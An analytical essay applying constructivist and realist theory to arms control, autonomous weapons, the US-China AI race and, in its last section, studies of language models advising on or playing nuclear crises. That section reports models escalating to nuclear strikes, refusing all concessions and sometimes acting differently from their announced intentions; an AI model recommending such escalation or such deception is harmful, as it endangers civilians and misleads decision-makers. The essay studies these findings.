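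In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Finland announced two weeks later that it would leave too, and its parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Ukraine, another member, accepted American mines in 2024 and declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the treaty does not allow suspension or let a state leave while it is at war.

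All five states that withdrew from the convention banning anti-personnel mines border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad. Their governments said that Russia had become more dangerous and that they could not deny themselves a weapon it used freely. They had also watched Russian minefields stop much of Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. This looks like cultural selection in Wendt's sense, although it was not entirely clear how much the banned mines had contributed, because Russia had also laid many anti-vehicle mines, which the convention allows.

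In *To Tango Alone*, Ford (2020), then a senior American arms control official, had warned against relying on such norms. Ford argued that Western leaders had drawn too simple a lesson from constructivists such as Wendt. They saw that threats depend partly on what people believe, and concluded that they could change those beliefs by setting a good example. Ford pointed out that the American nuclear arsenal shrank to about 13% of its Cold War peak because tensions had eased, and that reductions became harder once governments felt threatened again. On this view, states disarm when they feel safe, and a treaty cannot make them feel safe when a neighbour is arming.

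The mine withdrawals fit Ford's argument well, but they don't contradict Wendt's. He expected states to bind themselves only while doing so seemed fairly safe, and it seemed much less safe after Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland and its neighbours had joined the convention when they saw Russia as a difficult rival, and they left once they saw it as a state that might try to destroy them. Whether one calls this a change of threat or a change of role, it led them to give up the ban. The withdrawals would be stronger evidence against Wendt's theory if the five states had left while relations with Russia were good.

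Norway is the only NATO member with a Russian land border that stayed in the mine ban convention. Its foreign minister regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that if European states weakened the ban, fighters elsewhere would find it easier to use mines. Norway may hold the norm more deeply than its neighbours do. It also gives up less by keeping the rule, because its border with Russia, in the far north, is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340.

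For the five states that left, the evidence supports the second degree. They kept the rule while it seemed to require little sacrifice, and Finland even destroyed about a million mines, but they reconsidered when the sacrifice grew. They also withdrew openly, through the legal procedure, and promised to respect the other laws of war, whereas a government indifferent to the rule could have rebuilt its stocks in secret. With a third-degree commitment, a government would have declined to lay mines even if it agreed with its generals that they would help to defend the country.

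### Human control over nuclear weapons

Military uses of artificial intelligence are so new that states are still deciding what the rules should be. They have come closest to agreement on who should decide to launch a nuclear weapon. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but this was the first time China and the United States had done so together. Each government included the point in its own published account of the meeting. They signed no treaty, and neither can check what the other builds.

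Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of needing "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

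The promise thus became broader but less definite between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 both governments named a particular decision in writing. Bessent's version would cover every air strike and drone attack that uses AI, but only he described it as an agreement. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to switching a system on in the morning. The published texts contain no Chinese promise about drones.

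Even the 2024 statement shows little about how deeply the two governments hold the norm, because keeping to it requires almost no sacrifice. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake or to take the decision to use nuclear weapons out of his hands. A government might be tempted to break the norm if it feared losing its leaders before they could respond to an attack, since a missile fired from a nearby submarine may arrive in less than ten minutes. It might then want a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called Perimeter, which could pass on the order to retaliate if the leadership was dead, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

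So the evidence supports the second degree at most. It would support a deeper one if a government learned that its rival had automated part of its launch decision, concluded that this made its own forces more vulnerable, and still kept people in charge of its own launches. Without such a crisis, we could check whether the two states write the rule into their military doctrine and keep it there when relations get worse.

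### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Weapons that select and attack targets without further human action are a harder subject, because many armies already see a use for them. Chesterman (2026) recounts in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that campaigners began organizing against them around 2009, and that a UN special rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013. States began discussing them in Geneva the following year, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. A formal group of government experts has met since 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. It has not agreed on which weapons to ban, or even on a definition.

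Consensus rules let one government block a decision, so supporters of a treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024, 166 states, including the United States, voted for a resolution on the subject, and three, including Russia, voted against. In November 2025, 156 states supported a similar resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia in opposing it. The following February, only 35 of the 85 governments at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

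The Geneva group had until its treaty's review conference in November 2026 to finish a set of elements for a possible agreement. States would still have to negotiate any treaty afterwards and decide whether it should be binding. Chesterman describes international responses to AI in general as "overwhelmingly non-binding", and he doubts that this will change without a disaster. The ban on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Opponents of autonomous weapons have mostly had to describe what might happen rather than point to a disaster like these.

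The votes show that the states that want rules are largely not the ones that would have to change their plans because of them. A government that has no autonomous weapons and could not afford many loses nothing by voting for a ban, and it may gain some protection. It may also believe in the ban, but its vote is no evidence that it does. The states with the most advanced weapons have internalized only the general rule that the laws of war apply, which they interpret for themselves and follow to the second degree (out of self-interest) at best. If a leading military power gave up an autonomous weapon that had proved effective in its own tests, while its rivals were still building theirs, that would be evidence of a deeper norm.

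### When practice comes before law

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argued in 2018 and in later work that soldiers and engineers may already be setting a standard that diplomats in Geneva are arguing about. Most research on norms describes a public process, in which campaigners persuade governments, governments negotiate a rule, and armies then follow it. Tannenwald's history of the nuclear taboo largely describes such a process. Bode and Huelss argue that norms can also start with what armies do. An army designs a weapon, trains people to operate it and uses it in battle. Other armies do the same, until everyone involved regards this use as normal, although nobody ever debated whether it was right.

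Air defence is the main example. Since the Cold War, armies and navies have used systems such as the American Patriot and Phalanx, which can detect an incoming missile, choose a target and, in some modes, fire without waiting for an order. The operator's role has shrunk to watching a screen and stepping in if something looks wrong. In 2003 a Patriot battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had very little time to question the system's identification.

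The practice of giving operators only a few seconds to supervise a weapon spread without any government announcing that this was enough human control, and it now affects the negotiations. States that own such systems do not want to ban them, so they treat them as examples of acceptable weapons. Any definition of proper human control then has to include an operator who can do little more than press a button in time. American policy leaves room for this. Since 2012 it has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what counts as appropriate depends largely on what armies are used to.

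The war in Ukraine is changing what armies are used to. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that loses its link usually misses. Engineers have responded with software that keeps a drone on its target for the last stretch of the flight. A person chooses the target beforehand but may not be able to call off the attack during that stretch. If, to use invented numbers, 30% of piloted drones get through the jamming and 70% of those with the software do, an army without the software needs more than twice as many drones to get the same number of hits. Few commanders would accept that for long to keep a pilot in control for ten more seconds.

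Drawing on Bode's later work, Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathize with its defence against Russia. He compares this with NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999, which some international lawyers called illegal but legitimate. Russia later used similar arguments to justify taking Crimea and invading Ukraine. When governments make an exception for a friend, others may treat it as a general permission.

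Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think smaller wars could lower standards for everyone. They report that AI tested in battle is already spreading and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange what they have learned. States at war have little time and few resources, so they may field systems they would have tested for longer in peacetime. The erosion of norms is one of five factors that recur in their accounts of how such wars could lead to larger catastrophes. They judge the direction of these effects rather than their size, and they consider the danger that people will lose control of AI systems the most speculative part of their analysis.

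Wendt's objection to Waltz, that regular conduct is not yet a norm, also applies to Bode and Huelss. If every army uses autonomous drones because piloted ones fail, this may be only a common habit, without a shared belief that it is acceptable. Bode and Huelss therefore need to show that people's standards have changed as well as their behaviour. Other governments' silence about Ukraine's conduct is some evidence of this, though a government may stay silent about an ally's conduct and still condemn the same conduct by Russia. Carpenter and Montgomery's finding is also evidence on a small scale, since people who had only imagined bombing a city became more willing to call it legal.

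Bode and Huelss's argument also makes it harder to separate ideas from competition. In Ukraine, jamming gives an advantage to armies whose weapons need less human control, and a norm that permits less control may then form around what those armies do. Competition would then have produced an idea that could shape how states behave even where there is no jamming. For now, the belief that brief or nominal supervision is enough seems to have reached the second degree, because armies accept it where it helps them win. It would have reached the third if they kept people out of the decision even when they had plenty of time and a secure link. The opposite belief, that a person should control each attack, would have reached the third degree in an army that kept its pilots in control to the end of every flight and accepted that more of its drones would miss.

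## Is the AI race between the United States and China made by beliefs about it?

Many American politicians and technology executives describe artificial intelligence as a race with China that the United States must win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks this description was largely false when Americans began using it, but that they could make it true by acting on it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (first circulated in 2025), he looked for signs that China was racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He concluded that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

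If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy like the one between Ego and Alter. Americans expect China to race, so they cut off its supply of chips and drop rules that might slow their own companies. Chinese leaders see this and decide they had better race too. Such a prophecy has to be false at first and come true later, so we need to know what China was doing at first and whether that has changed. Ó hÉigeartaigh says only that this could happen, because he does not think China has started racing.

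### What would count as racing?

A country can want good AI without racing other countries to develop it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a country is racing when its main aim in developing advanced AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as the most competent people. A racing country avoids anything that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors.

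A race also needs a finish line. Countries compete to be rich, but they don't race to reach a particular level of GDP. In AI, the proposed finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead big enough for "complete world domination".

A government that believed the race had this finish line would probably spend heavily from public funds on the most advanced systems, gather chips and researchers in one project, and keep the results secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw little of this in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and researchers still moved between companies and countries. Many leading models had open weights, meaning anyone could download and run them.

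The American government talks as if it were in a race but has not always acted that way. Its 2025 AI Action Plan declares a race for global dominance. Yet in December 2025 Donald Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip. A government convinced that the winner would rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it win. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the sale by arguing that AI progress had levelled off, which turned out to be wrong.

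### Who promoted the race story

American fears began with a plan, published by China's State Council in 2017, to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American companies used those fears. These examples come from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a summary of the research by one of the four, published in Transformer.

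| Who | When | What they argued | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | 2018 | Limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Fewer rules |
| A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | 2021 | The United States was not prepared for China's progress | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls |
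| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | 2024 | Allied democracies should build powerful AI first | Less access to chips for their rivals |
| Campaigners paid by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | A Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| OpenAI | 2025 | American AI must prevail over Chinese authoritarian AI | Faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules |

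Some of those who warned about competition from China profited greatly from it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, whose executives had warned loudly about China, won military contracts worth up to $10 billion.

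The story also affected policy. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. Trump's advisers kept the idea of a race but drew different conclusions from it. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, used it to justify repealing Biden's safety order.

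Companies that agreed the United States was in a race with China could still want opposite policies. Anthropic wanted to keep American chips out of China, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling them there. They disagreed partly about how close AGI was, since there is less reason to deny China chips if no one is about to build AGI. Despite such disagreements, three American administrations in a row have treated China as their most important competitor in AI, according to Cai Cuihong of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

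The promoters could still be right, because a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. Not everyone involved had something to sell, either. Jason Matheny, who helped prepare the chip controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Lobbying may explain why officials in Washington heard so much about the race, but not why they believed in it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies were racing each other to AGI and using China as the excuse. If so, much of the spending would continue even if China gave up AI, because OpenAI would still fear Google. Competition between companies under one government is not anarchy, and neither Waltz nor Wendt set out to explain it.

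### What does China want?

China's official plans do not look like a race to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls for spreading AI through industry to help the economy and deal with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean AI with many uses. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A state project to build AGI would need to bring the country's computing power together, and the government has made no concerted effort to do so.

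The United States also appears to be ahead in AI spending. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, has raised about $2 billion, including its initial public offering. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China.

But a country may spend little on something either because it doesn't want it or because it can't get it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Upland's thirty quiet years present the same difficulty. If China had all the chips it wanted, it might still ignore AGI, or it might start building it at once.

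Other evidence points to larger ambitions. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen calling AI the "strategic commanding height" of competition among major powers. In October 2025, CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) noted that Alibaba had publicly adopted superintelligence as a goal. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, writes that a year later Zhipu wanted its next model to train itself entirely. His impression is that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence.

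Chinese writers use the language of racing too. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026), a commentary from September, describes an escalating contest between models and a narrowing gap with the United States. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, which a Beijing company released in July, ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison. However, Kimi K3 and the latest models from DeepSeek and Zhipu have open weights, so rivals can download them. A government seeking domination would not usually let its companies share their best work this way. But giving models away is also a good way for companies that are behind to win customers.

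The case that China is not racing relies heavily on a few people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ó hÉigeartaigh for it, and they cite him again in a later article with Rendall. The agreement among these papers therefore adds little to his own evidence. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public", and a state with a secret project would look the same.

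In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), which warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint. It also warns that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, systems could develop goals that people never intended and might threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on this danger in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

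The essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for anyone to slow down. One reason for thinking that China would not race was that most of its influential advisers doubted AGI was near. If China's leaders take an intelligence explosion seriously, they have more reason to want an agreement with Washington, but also more reason to want to reach AGI first.

### Has China taken up the role of rival?

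Wendt would look first at how the two governments have treated each other. The first Trump administration put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed organizations. Biden added the chip controls, and Washington later put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the same list. The governments that set up an international network of AI safety institutes left Chinese institutions out.

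These acts treat China as a rival, limiting its power without denying its right to exist. Some promoters of the race went further. In Amodei's 2024 essay, authoritarian countries would either become democratic in exchange for the benefits of AI or face a superior army. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to win and then negotiate. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seemed to assume Washington could either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. No American administration has adopted that as policy. But a Chinese official who read both essays might reasonably conclude that losing the race would end the regime, which is the kind of treatment states expect from enemies.

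American AI companies gain from having an opponent, as arms makers did in Wendt's account of adversary symbiosis. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for them because it wins them government patronage. But they fit Wendt's account only partly. He also expected groups on each side to provoke the other side into staying hostile, and most of these companies wanted contracts and light regulation whatever Beijing did.

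China has responded partly in kind. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should master advanced chips and basic software, and Phenomenal World (2025) judged the American restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which each round of American controls and Chinese countermeasures makes the next worse. Abiri thinks that Beijing has also begun to sacrifice regulation for speed, though he acknowledges the evidence is circumstantial. In July 2023, for example, Beijing dropped a draft requirement that companies get a licence before launching a generative AI service, but kept its censorship rules.

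This is good evidence that American pressure made China more determined to be self-reliant, but weaker evidence that it created China's ambitions, since Xi was already talking about the high ground four years before the chip controls. Pursuing self-reliance is also not the same as racing to AGI, because a country that only wanted AI in its factories would need its own chips just as badly once it could no longer depend on buying them.

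Transformer describes a moment when talk of an AI race may have helped make it real. Chinese and foreign experts were meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US government released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. If talk of a race weakens the Chinese officials and scientists who oppose racing, it can change China's policy without changing its technology. This is only one person's remark, but researchers could look for the same effect elsewhere.

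So far Chinese officials have mostly declined the role of enemy. When American officials started calling AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, China's foreign ministry said it respected the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The *Qiushi* essay blames "certain countries" for export controls and for turning AI into a security matter, but proposes that states build trust through easy subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Neither gesture requires much sacrifice from China. By the standard Wendt applied to Gorbachev, China would have to give up something valuable before a suspicious American government had much reason to believe it.

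### What if the winner could dominate everyone?

A realist can accept this history and still think that China's rhetoric matters very little. In Mearsheimer's version of realism, called offensive realism, a state is safest when it is much stronger than every other state. He thought no state could dominate the world, mainly because armies cannot easily cross oceans and great powers have nuclear weapons. AI might remove these obstacles. Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in a 2019 chapter on global hegemony, and Rendall and colleagues cite him for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage could turn anarchy into a hierarchy in which every other state had to obey it. If that is possible, a government has to watch what its rival can build, whether or not the rival has said anything about a race.

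The scores in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper help to show when this argument works. The paper begins with the game as people who favour racing see it. The table gives one state's scores, and the other's are symmetric.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will hold back, so beliefs about the rival could not have started the race, and reassurance could not stop it. A race can be a self-fulfilling prophecy only where a state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

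Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the scores are wrong. They cut the score for two racing states from 2 to 1, because haste makes disasters more likely, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. Even with these changes, a state loses nothing by racing. If the other state holds back, racing and holding back both score 3. If the other races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so racing is better if there is any chance that the other will race. The conclusion changes if a state that races alone may also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowers the score for racing alone to 2, for example, holding back is better for any state that is more than 50% confident that the other will hold back too.

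They rely more on the argument that a state can influence what its rival does. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of holding back if the state holds back, but only a 20% chance if it races. With their revised scores, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. This argument is good if each government can see what the other is doing in time to respond, but it fails if one of them can build the decisive system in secret.

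But fear of domination makes restraint harder. If a state that held back alone would lose its independence, we might score that outcome as −6 instead of 0. The state would then need to be 87.5% confident that its rival would hold back, rather than 50%, which is close to the 8/9 needed in the earlier game. A decisive advantage would also weaken the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in Axelrod's repeated game. If two governments each saw a 50% chance that the next generation of AI would settle the race, they would see only a 50% chance of another round, and tit-for-tat needs a two-thirds chance.

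This is a serious problem for Wendt, because several of his ways out of enmity take many years. AI could also remove the material condition for adversary symbiosis, which nuclear weapons have guaranteed for the great powers. Rendall and colleagues review the fear that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a defence that stops every missile. If so, the first state to have such an AI could disarm its enemy, and by Wendt's own account states that see each other as enemies do this when they can. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this will happen because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

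Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there may be no single improvement in AI that gives a decisive advantage. An AI thirty steps along might dominate one fifteen steps along, while a lead of one step might give very little. The leader would also struggle to get far ahead, because followers can copy, spies can steal a model, and a frightened rival can sabotage or even bomb data centres. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence, just as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself.

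An intelligence explosion could upset these calculations, because a lead of a few months might grow very quickly once AI did most of the research. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, and AI already does a good deal of the programming behind new AI, so a careful government can't rule out a decisive advantage. But that possibility can also be a reason not to race. In 2025 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argued with the researcher Dan Hendrycks against a crash programme to build superhuman AI. They thought China would not accept a lasting imbalance and might retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Schmidt had earlier chaired the commission that warned about China, and Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement that January telling Trump that America must win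 the AI war.

Rendall and colleagues share much of the realists' fear. They think a race could be lost, that it could start a war, and that either country could lose control of what it built. They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still looked harmless, but think an attack much more likely if one saw an intelligence explosion under way in the other. Unlike a strict realist, they think the race can still be avoided. They want Washington to share what it learns about making AI safe, as it once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. In Wendt's terms this would be a common fate, but both governments would have to believe in the danger. In September 2026 Trump was comparing such fears to hoaxes.

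### Telling the two kinds of race apart

Two hostile powers with advanced AI would compete under either explanation, so most of what has happened since 2017 is consistent with both. The kind of belief also matters, because Wendt's theory concerns what states think of each other. The belief that the first superintelligence will rule the world is about machines, and someone who holds it might race even against a country they like. The table compares what each explanation predicts.

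| What might happen | If beliefs about each other drive the race | If capabilities drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Relations improve while AI keeps advancing | Both countries ease off | Both carry on |
| Companies in a friendly country catch up with American ones | Washington leaves them alone | Washington tries to slow them down |
| China gets all the advanced chips it wants | It spreads them through industry | It concentrates them on the most powerful systems |
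| Leads in AI keep disappearing within months | Talk of a race continues as long as the distrust does | The race loses its urgency |

The improvement in US-China relations in the autumn of 2026 was a small test of this question, and the result favors the realists. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that just after his September summit with Xi, Trump said the United States would not slow down or cooperate with China on AI. The reason he gave reporters was the American lead, not Chinese hostility: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." However, one cordial summit does not undo years of distrust, and by November Trump was speaking of guardrails.

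American treatment of friendly countries supports Wendt's argument. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen close allies and partners buy advanced chips fairly freely and limited sales to most other countries. This resembles his comparison of British and North Korean weapons. The rule is not a decisive test, because none of those allies was about to overtake the United States in AI. We would learn more if a British or Japanese company built the world's best model and the American government had to decide whether to keep letting that company buy chips.

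The shrinking lead also supports Wendt's argument, though less clearly. If American advantages last only months, a government that cared only about capabilities should have become less anxious to win, but the talk of winning has continued. A realist can answer that the next lead might last.

How China uses foreign chips will be better evidence of its aims than any speech. If its companies can buy the H200 in large numbers and still put most of their effort into factories, hospitals and cheap open models, then the AI+ Initiative probably describes what China wants, and a shortage of chips was not what kept it from pursuing AGI. The clearest evidence would be the timing of a Chinese project to build AGI. If Beijing started one soon after new American restrictions or threats, when AI itself had not changed much, the race would have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it started one after a sudden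 advance in AI, with relations no worse than before, the realists would have the better explanation.

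## Could AI advisers make states see each other as more hostile, or less?

Governments learn about their rivals mostly from reports, which their staff have begun to write with AI. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe a US Air Force chatbot for service members and a State Department hub that encourages diplomats to try AI in their work. If these systems tend towards hostile interpretations of other states, they could affect how Ego interprets Alter's first move. AI could also make Ego's interpretation more accurate.

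### How a view of world politics gets into a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of text. Suppose that in nine out of ten passages about a rival massing troops, the threatened government responds with troops of its own. A model trained on those passages will tend to continue a new story the same way, although nobody told it that governments should behave like this. Historians write far more about crises that led to war than about quarrels that foreign ministries settled by letter.

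Research on this question largely began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that models playing national leaders tended to escalate. They suggested, without testing the idea, that this might be partly because scholars write more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate.

Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and this may make the model more restrained. Finally, the user adds instructions and may tell the model which state is the enemy.

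Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found signs that the language of the training text matters. In the paper's game, a model advised a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching always won, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese reasoning.

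Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, and that models learn this focus from it. If so, models can acquire a society's norms through that society's language. But prompting in French also reduced Claude Sonnet's launches to zero, while Gemini Pro launched every time in French, and five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Claude had also translated the prompts. The experiment shows that language can change a model's advice, but it doesn't show that the memory of Hiroshima is the reason.

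### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from thirty actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the side that escalated further gained territory. Occasionally an accident made an action harsher than the model had chosen, and the opponent did not learn that it was an accident.

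In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of accidents. No model chose any of the eight actions, out of thirty available, that involved some concession.

The widely reported 95% figure exaggerates how often the models used nuclear weapons. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model used them in at most 11% of its actions. Both figures can be right, because the 95% figure counts every game with at least one strike. A player with an 11% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 83% of fifteen-turn games.

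Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended. The table leaves out games that a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 usually held back in open-ended games, and its opponents took advantage, as a realist would expect. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and mostly won. This resembles Axelrod's repeated game, in which restraint benefits a player only if another round is likely. Payne cautions that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

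Other results favour Wendt. In a scenario about an alliance, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for forty turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. A game between Claude and Gemini in the same scenario reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within sixteen turns. Both games had the same military balance and no common government, but the players were different. Payne takes this as evidence against the structural realist view that material power determines outcomes.

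We can learn less from the games about where enmity comes from, because Payne's instructions already supplied it. Payne told one side that its opponent's leader was erratic and had a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and told the other that it faced "an imperialist power determined to maintain global hegemony". One side's gain was also always the other's loss. Payne replies that models with identical instructions behaved very differently, so the instructions did not determine what they did. This is a good answer for the differences between the models, but the instructions could still explain what the models had in common, such as never making a concession. To test Wendt's argument, a researcher could give two states no history and let both gain from cooperating, as in the story of the island.

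### Advice to real countries

Jensen and colleagues tested seven models, all now old, on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and put different countries into the same situations. When the only choice was whether to use force, three models advised the United States and Britain to use it more than half the time, but none advised China, India or Russia to do so that often. When a threat of force was also an option, the smaller of two Llama models recommended force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. Jensen and colleagues conclude that institutions can shape these leanings through training, and they quote the phrase "LLMs are what you make of them", echoing Wendt's title.

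A later study by much the same team, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The scenarios were otherwise identical, so the difference came from the models' existing expectations about each country. Some of these expectations may be reasonable, since nuclear doctrines differ. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers given to China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

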